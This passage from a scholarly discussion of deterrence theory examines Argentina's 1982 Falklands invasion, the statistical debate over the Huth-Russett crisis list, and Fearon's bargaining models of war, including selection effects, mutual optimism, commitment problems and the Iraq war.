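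British policy on sovereignty was firmer. In 1980 a junior minister, Nicholas Ridley, proposed giving Argentina the title to the islands and leasing them back. Members of Parliament harshly attacked the idea, and ministers kept promising that the islanders' wishes would decide the matter. Lawrence Freedman's official history of the campaign, published in 2005, describes a dilemma shared by several successive governments, which would neither hand over the islands against the inhabitants' will nor pay to defend them. The ambassador in Buenos Aires complained in 1981 of a policy of "general Micawberism", after the Dickens character who trusts that something will turn up.

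Britain met two of the four conditions that Lebow used in *Between Peace and War* by defining its commitment and making it public. On the other two, it had some of the means to defend that commitment, though they were far away and shrinking, and it had shown very little resolve.

### The junta's decision

A new military junta took over in Argentina in December 1981. General Leopoldo Galtieri became president, and Admiral Jorge Anaya, who commanded the navy, was the strongest advocate of retaking the islands. Planning began that month. The junta wanted to recover the islands before January 1983, the 150th anniversary of British rule. The planners had in mind a date later in 1982.

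Argentina's military regime was under pressure at home. Inflation was above 100 per cent, the economy was shrinking, and the regime had killed thousands of its own citizens in the previous decade. On 30 March 1982 the unions held the largest protest in years, and the police broke it up. Diplomacy was also failing. At talks in New York in February, Argentina asked for monthly meetings and a one-year deadline. On 1 March its foreign ministry announced that if this did not work, Argentina would be free to choose another procedure.

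A smaller dispute then brought the invasion date forward. On 19 March, scrap-metal workers who had arrived on an Argentine naval transport raised their flag on South Georgia, a British island some 800 miles east of the Falklands. Britain sent *Endurance* there with a party of marines. The junta feared that Britain would reinforce the region before it could act, and on 26 March it decided to invade within days.

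The Argentine junta planned a limited operation. Its forces would take the Falkland Islands with as little bloodshed as possible and leave a small garrison, and the junta would then negotiate while holding them. The plan depended on the junta's belief that Britain would not fight for the islands.

Lebow treats that belief as motivated bias, because the junta needed a success and so had a strong motive to dismiss the prospect of war with Britain. He also suggests that Argentines saw the seizure as the end of a colony, with India's capture of Goa from Portugal in 1961 as an encouraging precedent, while the British saw it as aggression of the sort they associated with the 1930s.

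Argentina's own inquiry was harsher. A commission of retired officers under General Benjamín Rattenbach reported in 1983 that the junta had prepared very badly and had not planned for a British military response. It called the war a military adventure and thought the wish to revive the regime's political fortunes had influenced the decision to invade.

The junta's need for support at home is easier to document than the effect of that need on its decision to invade. The junta made the decision four days before the union protest and had started planning months earlier. That timing fits Fravel's doubts that the war was diversionary. Galtieri may well have welcomed the popularity that recovering the islands would bring, yet gone to war for other reasons.

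### Whether Britain made a threat

British ministers did not expect an invasion. In July 1981 the government's intelligence committee judged that Argentina would probably start with diplomatic and economic pressure, though it did not rule out force if Argentina lost hope of a peaceful transfer. On 3 March 1982 Margaret Thatcher, the prime minister, wrote on a telegram from Buenos Aires that Britain must make contingency plans. But she and Carrington did not order a nuclear submarine south until 29 March, the day after the Argentine fleet sailed. She told Franks's committee that she had never expected a direct invasion because it was "such a stupid thing to do", and the CIA had thought much the same about an attack by Sadat.

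Lebow explains this too by motivated bias. Parliament kept ministers from compromising, and they would not pay for a garrison, so they found it comfortable to believe that Argentina would not attack. Franks's committee thought the announcement about *Endurance* unwise, but it held that nobody could have foreseen the invasion on 2 April and that the government was not to blame for the junta's decision. The evidence fits Lebow's account in one respect, since ministers had an obvious interest in believing that Argentina would not attack. But the junta decided so late that even a careful observer in mid-March would have found no order to invade.

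Ronald Reagan gave the first clear warning that Britain would fight when he telephoned Galtieri, at Thatcher's request, on the evening of 1 April. The landing was only hours away, and Galtieri would not call it off.

Before that, outsiders mostly had to infer Britain's threat from its size. Even Thatcher did not know what she could threaten. Her defence officials had been telling her how hard it would be to retake the islands. Then, on the evening of 31 March, the head of the navy, Sir Henry Leach, told her that he could assemble a task force and that she should send it. Since the prime minister herself was unsure two days before the invasion whether Britain could fight, the junta could doubt it without wishful thinking.

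Suppose the junta, like the earlier challenger, valued the status quo at −5 and would attack if it put the chance of resistance below one half. Southern Thule, *Endurance* and the carrier sale could easily have led an unbiased observer to put that chance at 20 or 30 per cent. The junta's mistaken belief that Britain would not fight is therefore weaker evidence of bias than it seems. The case also gives little support to Lebow's general finding that challengers attack defenders whose commitments appear credible, because Britain's commitment did not appear credible.

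The better evidence of bias comes from after the invasion. The British task force began to leave Portsmouth on 5 April and took weeks to arrive. As it sailed south, any reasonable observer would have thought it more likely that Britain would fight. The junta sent reinforcements but would not withdraw on terms that Britain could accept. By then cheering crowds had filled the square outside the presidential palace, and withdrawal would have harmed Galtieri far more than never invading. His conduct is consistent both with clinging to the hope that Britain was bluffing and with judging that losing a war was no worse for him than backing down.

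The war ended on 14 June with an Argentine surrender. It had killed 649 Argentines, 255 British servicemen and three islanders. Galtieri lost power within days, and elections the following year ended military rule.

### Why weaker states start wars

The political scientist T. V. Paul put both wars into a general theory in *Asymmetric Conflicts* (1994), along with four others begun by the weaker side, including Japan's attacks on Russia in 1904 and on the United States in 1941. He asked when leaders who know they are weaker will nevertheless attack, and proposed four conditions that make it more likely:

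1. They have a strategy with limited aims, such as seizing a piece of territory quickly and then holding it, so they do not have to defeat the whole of the stronger side's forces.
2. They have offensive weapons that give them an advantage for a short time.
3. They expect a great power to support them, or at least to limit how far the stronger side can go.
4. Power at home has recently shifted to insecure or militaristic leaders.

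Egypt fits the first three conditions well. It planned only a limited crossing of the Suez Canal, it had new missiles, and its Soviet patron supplied its arms and would not want to see it crushed. The fourth is less clear, since Sadat had been president for three years, though he had replaced the commanders who opposed him.

Argentina had limited aims and a new junta, but it met the other two conditions less clearly. It had ordered fourteen French strike aircraft armed with Exocet anti-ship missiles, but had received only five aircraft and five missiles by April 1982. The most it could expect from a great power was American neutrality. The junta was on good terms with the Reagan administration but overestimated how much that would count against the American alliance with Britain.

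Paul's theory is useful here because it includes conditions that fit each side of the debate. His first three conditions describe opportunity. A rational deterrence theorist could accept all three, since each either raises the value to the challenger of a war that the defender resists or makes full resistance less likely. The fourth fits Lebow and Stein's account. But Paul's sample, like theirs, contains only failures of deterrence.

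### The two accounts compared

Setting out the facts of both wars in order makes it easier to see how much each account explains.

| Fact | Rational deterrence theory | Lebow and Stein's account |
|---|---|---|
| Egypt did not attack in 1971 or 1972 | Explains it: the only plan was a war Egypt would lose | Explains it in part: Sadat still had hopes of diplomacy |
| Sadat dismissed the generals who held back | Explains it poorly: the same threat had deterred them | Explains it: a leader under pressure overrode warnings |
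| Egypt attacked although sure that Israel would fight | Explains it, if the limited crossing counts as a separate option | Explains the motive, but finds no wishful thinking |
| Egypt planned to take only a narrow strip | Explains it: Israel's strength ruled out more | Explains it in part, as designing around that strength |
| The junta thought Britain would not fight | Explains it by Britain's weak signals | Explains it by the junta's need |
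| The junta had no serious plan for a British response | Explains it poorly | Explains it: planning would have meant admitting the risk |
| The junta stayed after the task force sailed | Explains it only by counting Galtieri's losses at home | Explains it by need and self-deception |
| Israel and Britain were both surprised | Says little about defenders' errors | Explains Britain's error better than Israel's |

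Argentina's failure to plan for war with Britain is the best evidence of bias in its case. A government that saw a 20 per cent chance of war would have had good reason to prepare, since the burden of preparing was small compared with the harm of losing. It was defensible to believe that Britain would probably not fight, but a calculating government would not have relied on that belief alone.

Israel's error fits Lebow and Stein's argument less well than Britain's does. Meir had some interest in believing that Egypt was deterred, because that belief allowed her to hold on to the Sinai. But she also thought Israel would win another war, so she had less need to believe it.

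Neither account explains Sadat's advance of 14 October. Until then he had avoided the kind of battle that Egypt was bound to lose. Syria was retreating and asking for help, and a rational ally might have acted on that, but Quandt doubts that Sadat would have run such a risk for a partner he no longer trusted. Sadat may have been overconfident after a week of success, but desperation doesn't explain that bias, because he was less desperate by then than he had been for three years.

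Both explanations also have trouble accounting for the date of Argentina's invasion. By the end of 1982, the patrol ship *Endurance* would have been withdrawn, the carrier *Invincible* would have been on its way to Australia, and the rest of Argentina's Exocet missiles would probably have arrived. An opportunist would have waited, and the junta's original timetable shows that its troubles at home had not ruled out waiting. The junta invaded early because a quarrel over scrap-metal workers convinced it that Britain was about to send reinforcements, although London had not yet decided to do so.

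## Counts of deterrence successes and failures

The histories of Egypt and Argentina cannot show how often threats work, because scholars chose these cases because deterrence had failed in them. Paul Huth and Bruce Russett compiled a list of crises that also included successes. They published a first version in 1984, covering 1900 to 1980, and by 1988 had revised it to 58 crises between 1885 and 1983. Much of the statistical dispute between the rational and psychological accounts has been about this list.

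### The Huth-Russett list

Every crisis on the list is a case of extended immediate deterrence. A challenger threatened one country, the protégé, and a defender replied with a threat of force on the protégé's behalf. Huth and Russett judged both threats by visible behaviour, such as official statements and troop movements. At least one leader who shaped policy on the challenger's side had to be recommending or considering force, and this had to be evident in official words or actions.

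They recorded a failure if the challenger went on to use force and the fighting killed more than about 200 people, or if the defender made large concessions under threat. Otherwise they recorded a success. Fearon counted 34 successes among the 58 threats, or 59 per cent.

Huth used probit analysis, which estimates how much each factor changes the probability of an outcome, to find what predicted successful deterrence. In *Extended Deterrence and the Outbreak of War* (1988), he reported that threats worked more often when the defender could deny the challenger a quick victory, when it matched the challenger's military moves without exceeding them, and when it was firm but flexible in negotiation. They worked less often when the defender had bullied the same challenger, or backed down to it, in an earlier crisis. He could not reliably distinguish the effects of nuclear weapons, alliances, trade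 and arms sales from zero.

Huth's 1988 model classified 84 per cent of the outcomes correctly, whereas guessing "success" every time would have been right for 59 per cent. Huth and Russett took their results as support for rational deterrence theory. But the finding about matching moves also fits the critics' argument, since Huth thought a harsher response might provoke the challenger, much as Lebow and Stein had warned.

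### Lebow and Stein's recoding

Lebow and Stein (1990), in *Deterrence*, went back over the cases. They coded each one themselves and had students do the same independently. According to Fearon, they examined 67 cases from the two versions of the list, rejected 53 and set a few more aside for lack of evidence, which left ten. (Elsewhere in the same article he puts the rejected cases at 41 or 43.)

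Fearon reports that Lebow and Stein first found eight failures and three successes among these ten cases. The total was eleven because they split the Munich crisis of 1938, which Huth and Russett had treated as one case, into two encounters, one a success and the other a failure. They later merged the two into a single failure, so the final tally was eight failures and two successes.

The two successes that Lebow and Stein accepted were fragile. In 1964 the United States dissuaded Turkey from invading Cyprus, but by threatening to suspend economic aid rather than to fight. In May 1967 Egypt deterred an Israeli attack on Syria for about a week, but Israel attacked Syria that June. Huth and Russett listed neither case as a success, so Lebow and Stein accepted none of the Huth-Russett successes they examined.

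Lebow and Stein rejected some of Huth and Russett's cases as compellence rather than deterrence. In 1970, for example, Syria attacked Jordan, then halted under pressure from Israel and the United States. Lebow and Stein called this compellence because the attack had already begun, but Huth and Russett counted it as a deterrence success because deaths from the Syrian intervention had stayed below their threshold for a failure.

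### Proving that an attack was intended

Most of the rejected cases failed a different test, because Lebow and Stein found too little evidence that the challenger seriously meant to attack or that the defender seriously meant to resist. A threat cannot deter a challenger that was never going to attack. They argued that governments move troops for many reasons, so a scholar needs documents and other historical evidence to establish intent. They thought, for example, that Germany never seriously considered attacking France over Morocco in 1911, and that Iraq was probably bluffing when it threatened Kuwait in 1961.

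Huth and Russett (1990), in *Testing Deterrence Theory*, agreed that intent was an important problem but rejected Lebow and Stein's recoding. Documents that would show intent do not exist for many crises, yet Lebow and Stein had claimed that the challenger's intentions were uncertain in only one case on the list, Indonesia's dispute with the Netherlands over West Irian in 1962. Huth and Russett asked how they could know the intentions in the other cases. They also wanted rules that a researcher could apply without knowing how the crisis ended, which Lebow and Stein had not supplied. Lebow and Stein regarded the Soviet pressure on Turkey in 1946 as purely diplomatic, but Huth and Russett cited British intelligence reports of Soviet troop movements that March.

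Their more important objection was that requiring serious intent biases the sample. The requirement suits a study of how highly motivated leaders misjudge risk, but a test of when threats succeed must also include half-hearted challengers. A government that gives up early may never draw up the war plans that would prove it was serious, so the requirement is likely to exclude deterrence successes more often than failures.

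However, Huth and Russett were inconsistent about bluffs. In 1988 they said they had consulted historians to separate bluffs from real intentions to attack, but in 1990 they argued that a valid sample should include bluffing and probing. If a challenger only wanted to see how the defender would react and then withdrew, it is doubtful that the case should count as a success for deterrence.

Fearon thinks Lebow and Stein set too narrow a test when they rejected many cases because they saw too little evidence that the challenger would have attacked without the threat. War is destructive, so a challenger that can frighten the protégé into giving up territory has no reason to fight for it. A defender's threat may therefore have prevented a surrender of territory even if no attack was coming. Huth and Russett allowed for this by counting large concessions as failures, but classical deterrence theory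 does not specify how large a concession must be to count as one. The Munich crisis can be counted as either a success or a failure, because Britain and France helped to dissuade Hitler from an immediate attack on Czechoslovakia but also gave him part of the country.

### Why the most credible threats fail

Fearon argues that Lebow and Stein's low success rate is to be expected if challengers are rational. A leader who makes a public threat and then retreats loses standing at home, a penalty that Fearon calls an audience cost. A state with only a mild interest in the dispute will therefore avoid challenging a defender it expects to fight. The states that challenge such a defender anyway mostly have a strong motive and have already allowed for resistance. They learn little from the defender's threat during the crisis, even though it is highly credible.

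In a constructed example, success is again worth 10 to the challenger and a resisted attack is worth −20. Retreating after a counterthreat leaves the challenger 3 worse off than the status quo. Of every 100 states considering a challenge, 80 are opportunists that value the status quo at 0, and 20 are motivated states that value it at −18. Defenders who would fight if attacked always answer a challenge with a counterthreat. Defenders who would give way if attacked make a counterthreat one time in four.

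| | Doubtful defenders | Firm defenders |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of resistance, as seen before the crisis | 20% | 80% |
| States that challenge | All 100 | 20, all motivated |
| Challenges that meet a counterthreat | 40 | 17 |
| Chance of resistance, as seen after the counterthreat | 50% | 94% |
| Challengers that then back down | 32 | 0 |

An opportunist gains on average by probing a doubtful defender but loses by probing a firm one. If a doubtful defender issues a counterthreat, the opportunist's payoff is −5 for attacking and −3 for retreating, so it retreats. A motivated state attacks even when it believes there is a 94 per cent chance of resistance, because it expects to lose about 18 by attacking and 21 by retreating.

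A researcher who pools the two columns finds that 32 of 57 counterthreats (56 per cent) succeeded, while one who counts only the most credible counterthreats finds that all 17 failed. Yet the firm defenders' reputation had already kept 80 of 100 states from challenging at all. In this example, general deterrence worked best where immediate deterrence always failed, without anyone misjudging anything.

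Greater credibility is associated with failure across crises because the challengers differ. With everything else held constant, making a threat more credible would make it more likely to work.

Fearon compares two crises involving Germany. In 1902–03 Germany sent warships to make Venezuela pay its debts, after inquiries in Washington suggested that the United States would not object. Theodore Roosevelt then massed the American fleet in the Caribbean, and Germany accepted arbitration, although it was far from clear that Roosevelt would have gone to war. In July 1914 the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, apparently thought it about as likely as not that Russia would fight for Serbia. Once it mobilised, German leaders had little doubt that Russia would fight, but they went ahead.

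Britain's part in the 1914 crisis also fits the argument. German leaders thought British intervention less likely than Russian, and they discounted British warnings. But after a clearer warning arrived on 29 July, Bethmann briefly urged Austria-Hungary to show restraint. Trachtenberg attributes this change more to news of Russia's partial mobilisation. If he is right, that would weaken the contrast between the two threats. Fearon calls the case evidence supportive rather than decisive.

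### What the argument does to both sides

Lebow and Stein attributed the low rate of deterrence success they found to the biases of strongly motivated leaders. But they counted only crises with serious challengers and credible threats, the kind in the right-hand column. Rational challengers would also produce a low success rate in such crises, so the low rate is not evidence of bias.

Huth and Russett's higher rate is no better evidence that deterrence generally works. It covers only disputes in which a challenger had already decided to issue a threat, so it leaves out everyone whom general deterrence had stopped. Their list also cannot show directly what makes a defender's commitment effective, because an alliance that discourages most challengers may still be associated with failure among the few who remain.

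Fearon's argument does not rule out bias, though. A deterrence failure looks the same in a list of outcomes whether the challenger expected resistance, as in the example, or had convinced itself that there would be none.

Fearon (1994), in *Signaling versus the Balance of Power and Interests*, tested the selection argument on the same 58 cases. If the argument is right, deterrence should fail more often when there were visible signs of the defender's interest before the crisis. Alliances fitted this pattern. Allied defenders were somewhat more likely to fight if the protégé was attacked, but their threats during the crisis failed more often. But the simple correlation between alliance and success was only −0.12, and the effect became statistically significant only when Fearon adjusted for eight other variables.

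The results for trade did not fit Fearon's argument. Defenders that traded heavily with the protégé were more likely to fight for it, so challengers should have chosen these disputes with more care, and their threats should have been harder to stop. Instead, trade had almost no relationship with successful deterrence in the simple comparison, and a positive one after the adjustments. Fearon conceded that, unless this was a statistical accident, it looked like systematic misperception by challengers. He doubted that such a crude measure could detect misperception, since leaders knew far more about each dispute than a trade figure shows.

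The evidence on weak challengers supports Fearon better. When a minor power challenged a major power's protégé, the major power's threat succeeded in 18 of 20 cases, while fewer than half of the other threats succeeded. Misperception could explain this only if minor powers repeatedly overlooked a major power's strength until it responded. Fearon thinks it more likely that they tested the major power where they doubted its interest in the protégé, and withdrew when it showed that it cared.

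There was a similar disagreement about nuclear weapons. In crises after 1945, threats by nuclear defenders succeeded in 12 of 15 cases and threats by other defenders in 2 of 9. Huth, who had found no reliable nuclear effect in 1988, found one in a later analysis and suggested that psychological biases made nuclear threats more credible than they ought to be. Fearon attributed the pattern to which disputes challengers chose. Only one of the 15 nuclear defenders shared a border with the protégé, compared with five of the nine others, so challengers seem to have tested nuclear powers mainly over distant interests. His explanation is plausible but hardly proven, since there are only 24 cases.

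### Later tests

A study of general deterrence has to include periods when nobody issued a threat. In *General Deterrence between Enduring Rivals*, Huth and Russett (1993) followed pairs of long-standing rivals from 1945 onwards and asked when one of them started a militarised dispute. They compared rational deterrence theory with a broader model of rational decisions to start conflicts and a psychological model based on misperception and attitudes to risk. This was a fairer test than counting crisis outcomes. They found support for hypotheses from all three, so the results did not clearly favour either the rational or the psychological account.

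Danilovic built a new list of extended immediate deterrence cases from 1895 to 1985 for *Conceptual and selection bias issues in deterrence* (2001). She used stricter rules for identifying threats and added compromise as an outcome between success and failure. Compromise was the only outcome strongly associated with the balance of power, which suggests that coding cases only as successes or failures had hidden this relationship. She also found that more powerful states were less likely to give way, as she expected they would be if states select themselves into crises.

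Signorino and Tarar (2006), in *A Unified Theory and Test of Extended Immediate Deterrence*, reanalysed the 58 cases with a statistical model that represents each side's decision separately. Ordinary probit treats the outcome of a crisis as if it came from a single decision. In their model, the challenger estimates how likely the defender is to fight and chooses whether to attack, and the defender then chooses whether to resist. The model correctly classified 96.5 per cent of the challengers' decisions and 93.1 per cent of the outcomes. But it has 21 coefficients for 58 crises, and they dropped variables that were not statistically significant, so the close fit is weak evidence that it would predict new cases well.

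The most useful result of one study is that strengthening a defender can first make war more likely and then less likely. The study calculated the probability of war in three hypothetical crises. From one crisis to the next, the defender and protégé had more forces relative to the challenger, and trade and arms transfers also rose.

| Forces relative to the challenger's | Challenger holds back | Defender gives way | War |
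|---|---|---|---|
| One half | about 0% | 98% | 2% |
| Three quarters | about 0% | 4% | 96% |
| One and a quarter | 76% | about 0% | 24% |

A defender with half the challenger's strength would almost certainly abandon the protégé. A defender with three quarters of its strength would probably fight, but the challenger is not yet deterred. An observer who saw only these first two crises might conclude that arming the defender had provoked the challenger, as Lebow and Stein's account allows, although the model includes neither provocation nor bias.

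Signorino and Tarar acknowledge that they do not model the decision to start a crisis, so selection effects may remain. They too found that challengers were more willing to fight when there was an alliance.

The model also does not test whether challengers misjudge defenders, because it assumes that the challenger's estimate of resistance matches the one the model calculates. It infers how much each side values war from what the governments did, so if a leader attacked because he had talked himself into believing that the defender would stay out, his mistake would appear in the model as a taste for war or as random error.

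## Bargaining models of war and what they make of misperception

Several case-study researchers found that leaders often failed to foresee how another government would respond to a challenge, and took this as evidence against rational deterrence theory. *Rationality and Misperception in Deterrence Theory* (Wagner 1992) addressed their argument. Achen and Snidal had quoted Wagner's remark that nobody had satisfactorily modelled an uncertain challenger, but by 1992 game theorists were publishing such models. Wagner thought the critics' main point was about how leaders use the information they have, especially about other governments' commitments.

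A challenger can estimate the chance of resistance correctly and still be surprised. In Ellsberg's arithmetic, the base challenger attacks when it puts that chance at 20 per cent. If the estimate is right, one attack in five will still meet resistance that the challenger thought unlikely.

### Why war needs explaining

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) built a general theory on this kind of uncertainty, starting from the fact that war is costly. Suppose two states dispute $100. They can agree on a division, or each can pay $20 to fight for the whole sum with an even chance of winning. Fighting is then worth $30 on average to each state, so both do better with any split that gives each of them more than $30. Fearon calls these deals the bargaining range. To explain a war, we have to explain why the two sides didn't agree on any of them.

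The expected-utility arithmetic of the earlier debate explains why a desperate challenger wants a change, but not why the defender fails to offer it acceptable terms. A challenger that values the status quo at −12 and war at −8 will attack, but a defender that knew this could have kept the peace by offering it terms worth −7.

The argument assumes that leaders do not prefer a gamble to a sure thing of the same average value. Fearon thinks few leaders have had that preference, with Hitler a possible exception. The experiments that Jervis borrowed from Tversky and Kahneman make this assumption harder to defend, because people who see themselves as facing losses often choose the gamble. Fearon also assumes that the two sides can divide what they are fighting over. A throne is hard to divide, but states can usually add money or concessions on other issues to a deal, as when the United States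 bought Louisiana and Alaska.

That leaves two main reasons why rational governments might miss a bargain. They may have private information and a motive to misrepresent it, or they may be unable to commit to keeping the bargain. Egypt and Israel, which fought in 1973 and settled at Camp David five years later, may have had both problems. Sadat had made threats and not carried them out, so it was hard to tell when he was serious, and an Israeli withdrawal from the Sinai would have strengthened Egypt in any later quarrel.

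### A gamble on the other side's costs

Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 1. Each would win a war with probability 0.5, and both know it. War would cost A 0.1 and B either 0.1 or 0.4, and only B knows which. A makes a single demand, and B either accepts it or fights.

War is worth 0.4 of the prize to A. If B has low costs of war, war is also worth 0.4 to B, so B will concede up to 0.6 of the prize. If B has high costs, war is worth only 0.1 to B, so B will concede up to 0.9.

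| A demands | If B's cost is 0.1 | If B's cost is 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | B accepts, and A gets 0.6 | B accepts, and A gets 0.6 |
| 0.9 | B fights, and A expects 0.4 | B accepts, and A gets 0.9 |

Let *h* be the probability, as A sees it, that B has high costs. The larger demand is worth

0.9 × *h* + 0.4 × (1 − *h*) = 0.4 + 0.5*h*

and this is more than 0.6 whenever *h* is above 40 per cent. If *h* is 60 per cent, A expects 0.7 from demanding 0.9, and it accepts a 40 per cent chance of war to get it. If war comes, each side expects 0.4 from it, although an even split would have given both of them 0.5.

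Nobody in this example is biased, yet every war begins with A underestimating B's resolve, so a historian who studied only the wars would find the same error every time. If *h* is 30 per cent, A demands 0.6. In three cases out of ten, B is high-cost and would have conceded much more, but the historian would miss these cases because they don't end in war.

In this example, B can get better terms by arming, but it cannot reduce the risk of war. If B becomes stronger, so that it would win with probability 0.6, and A knows this, the most that B will concede falls to 0.5 or 0.8. A lowers its demands by the same amount and still gambles whenever *h* is above 40 per cent. Lake and Wan (2025), in *Paradigm Shift*, state as a general feature of the approach that power affects who gains more from a settlement, not how likely war is. The result depends on A being free to adjust its demands. A stronger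 defender can still deter a challenger that has a single plan, such as an all-out invasion.

### Why talking does not help

A learns nothing if B claims to have low costs, because both kinds of B have reason to say so. A high-cost B that passed for a low-cost one would face a demand of 0.6 instead of 0.9. Fearon proves more generally that if B loses nothing by making a statement and A does not choose its demands at random, A makes the same demand whatever B says, and the risk of war is the same as if B had said nothing.

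To be believed, a government has to do something that a bluffer would avoid, such as mobilising troops, signing an alliance or risking audience costs with a public threat. In the example, a high-cost B would accept any loss up to 0.3 to look like a low-cost one, so a gesture that involves a smaller loss is not enough. Many signals are convincing because they make war more likely, so a government that dreads war will not send them.

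Lebow attributed Berlin's disregard of warnings in July 1914 to wishful thinking. Fearon thinks German leaders discounted the warnings because they knew Russia had reason to bluff. On 18 July the German secretary of state, Gottlieb von Jagow, wrote to his ambassador in London that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". Three days later the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador to Russia that his country would not tolerate threats or military measures against Serbia, but Berlin took little notice.

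Bethmann also wanted to hide how firmly Germany was backing Austria. If people found out, Germany would look like the aggressor, and he would lose support among Social Democrats at home and in British public opinion. He therefore avoided asking London directly what it would do and pretended to go along with a British proposal for a conference. The British foreign secretary may not have seen the need for a stronger warning until 29 July.

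Jagow's letter fits both accounts. In it he dismissed the Russian foreign minister's warning three days before it came. An official might do this because he knew that a state could give such a warning without intending to fight, or because he had decided not to listen. Bethmann's concealment is better evidence for Fearon's account, because Bethmann knew why he was misrepresenting his position.

Bargaining theorists could therefore accept much of what the critics had found. Leaders in their models are uncertain, bluff, disbelieve true warnings and are surprised by the outcome. But the models did not include the claim that a leader's needs change his beliefs. Suppose the evidence supports a value of 30 per cent for *h*, but A's government badly needs a big success and convinces itself that the value is 60 per cent. It demands 0.9, which has an expected value of only 0.55, when it could have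 had 0.6 for certain. It also runs a 70 per cent risk of war that a government that followed the evidence would have avoided.

An observer could not tell this wishful A from an unbiased A with good grounds for its 60 per cent estimate. Over many such crises, the unbiased A would end up at war in 40 per cent of them and the wishful A in 70 per cent, but leaders do not face the same crisis often enough for anyone to compare the rates.

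### Optimism on both sides

In the example, A and B agreed about who would probably win. The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued that wars usually begin when two nations disagree about their relative strength. Fearon shows that war can happen without such a disagreement, but a large enough one can cause war by itself.

Suppose both sides know that war would cost each of them 0.1 of the value of the disputed stake. A puts its own chance of winning at 0.7, and B puts its own at 0.6. A will accept no less than 0.6 of the stake, and B will concede at most 0.5, so no bargain exists. The two estimates add up to 1.3, and the excess over 1 is larger than the 0.2 that war would cost the two sides together.

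Russia and Japan were in a similar position in 1904. Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly win, as did most European observers, and they refused any real compromise over Korea and Manchuria. The Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces in the region and knew more about its own largely untested army. But it could not use this knowledge to change Russian minds, because the Russians had no reason to believe a boast about the quality of Japanese troops, and revealing the plan of attack would have ruined it.

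Whether mutual optimism can be rational depends on why the two sides disagree. Leaders may be carried away by national pride, they may reason differently about something as complicated as a war, or each side may know something the other does not. Fearon adopts the game theorist John Harsanyi's standard that two rational people with the same information should reach the same probability, an assumption economists call common priors. By that standard, only secret knowledge is a fully rational source of disagreement.

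In *Mutual Optimism and War*, Fey and Ramsay prove that even with secret knowledge, rational states cannot go to war through mutual optimism if war requires both sides to prefer it to a settlement and both can see it coming. A state that sees its opponent ready to fight should infer that it has misjudged the opponent.

The estimates of 0.7 and 0.6 illustrate the reasoning. Suppose A has a secret weapon and thinks it equally likely that B has one or not. A would win with probability 0.85 if B has none and 0.55 if B has one, which averages 0.7. B does have one and is equally unsure about A, so its estimate of 0.6 is the average of 0.75 if A has none and 0.45 if A has one. Now suppose each knows that only an opponent with a secret weapon would refuse its terms. When both refuse, A lowers its estimate to 0.55 and B lowers its estimate to 0.45. The estimates now add up to 1, and both sides would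 rather accept any division that gives A between 0.45 and 0.65 than fight.

Fey and Ramsay's proof does not cover wars that one side can start alone. After Argentina seized the Falklands, for example, Britain could decide by itself whether to fight for them. But the result helps the psychological critics in crises where both governments negotiate up to the last day. If those governments go to war because each expects to win, at least one has failed to learn from the other's behaviour.

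Alastair Smith and Allan Stam drop the assumption of common priors. In their models of war, the two sides can start with different beliefs about how the fighting will go, even though neither is hiding anything. A then learns nothing from B's refusal, because A already knew that B was confident and thinks B is wrong. The two sides learn from battles instead. Once their estimates have moved to, say, 0.62 and 0.55, the excess is smaller than the remaining cost of war and they can settle. This explains naturally why wars end. But a theorist who can choose any pair of starting beliefs can explain any war, and has no explanation of why the beliefs differed.

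Jonathan Kirshner objected to Harsanyi's standard itself, arguing that intelligent people with the same information can disagree about something as uncertain as a war without being irrational. This seems right to me about most wars, which are too few and too different for anyone to estimate the odds from past cases. But his argument makes wishful thinking harder to identify, since a leader who ignores his generals can always say that he weighs the same facts differently.

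Fearon's own reading of the record also favours the critics here. If private information about military strength mattered much, leaders facing a stubborn opponent would conclude that the opponent was stronger than they had thought. He knew of no clear instance of this in any international crisis, although leaders often revised their view of an opponent's willingness to fight. He therefore suggested that the limits of human reasoning might explain disagreements about power better than private information does.

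### Wars that need no misperception

A commitment problem can cause war even when both sides know everything. Suppose two states, one of them declining, dispute a prize that yields 1 this year and 1 next year. The declining state would win a war with probability 0.8 this year but 0.2 next year. War costs each side 0.1, and whoever wins this year keeps the prize for both years.

If the declining state fights now, it expects 0.8 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.5. If it waits, the rising state can give it at most this year's entire prize, which is worth 1. Next year the rising state will offer only what a war would then be worth to the declining state, which is 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. Waiting therefore brings at most 1.1, so the declining state attacks. Both states would have preferred a deal that gave the declining state 0.8 each year to war, but nobody can hold the rising state to that deal once it is stronger.

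In this model, Fearon writes, the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept later, rather than an attack by its rival. He sees some of this fear in German and Austrian worries about a stronger Russia in the Balkans, but he doubts that it alone caused the war of 1914, since Berlin seems to have hoped at first that Russia would back down. Territory can create the same problem. In 1939 Finland refused to cede some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have wanted for the defence of Leningrad, partly because it expected him to use them to press for more.

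A large first-strike advantage can also make peace unenforceable. If two sides dispute a prize worth 1, war costs each of them 0.1, and attacking first raises either side's chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.65, then attacking first is worth 0.55 to each. No division of the prize can give both sides that much. Fearon thinks such advantages usually narrow the bargaining range and seldom eliminate it.

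Several challenges that Lebow and Stein attributed to need, including Japan's in 1941, look like commitment problems. But a leader may also imagine or exaggerate his country's decline. If the declining state's chance of winning would really fall only to 0.7, it could expect up to 1.6 from waiting, and the two sides could settle. If it believed the chance would fall to 0.2, that mistake would cause a war that accurate information would have prevented. Jack Snyder's finding that German generals exaggerated their neighbours' hostility before 1914 suggests that psychology can matter even in wars caused by commitment problems, which seem to need a psychological explanation least.

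### The Iraq war of 2003

*Two Cheers for Bargaining Theory* (Lake, 2010) used the Iraq War to test how much bargaining theory could explain. Lake agreed that Saddam Hussein could not credibly promise to stay disarmed, but he thought each government had created its own misunderstandings. The Bush administration believed Saddam was uniquely evil, while Saddam was trying to impress several audiences at once, and both formed what Lake calls self-deluding beliefs. The administration also ignored the cost of governing Iraq after the war. Lake, who had long worked within the rationalist approach, concluded that the field needed a new behavioural theory of war.

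*What Caused the Iraq War?* (Debs and Monteiro 2013) defends a rational explanation, treating a weapons programme as an investment that a rival may not detect. If a state could detect every programme, its threat of preventive war would deter the other side from starting one, and it would never have to fight over one. When detection is uncertain, the state may attack on suspicion.

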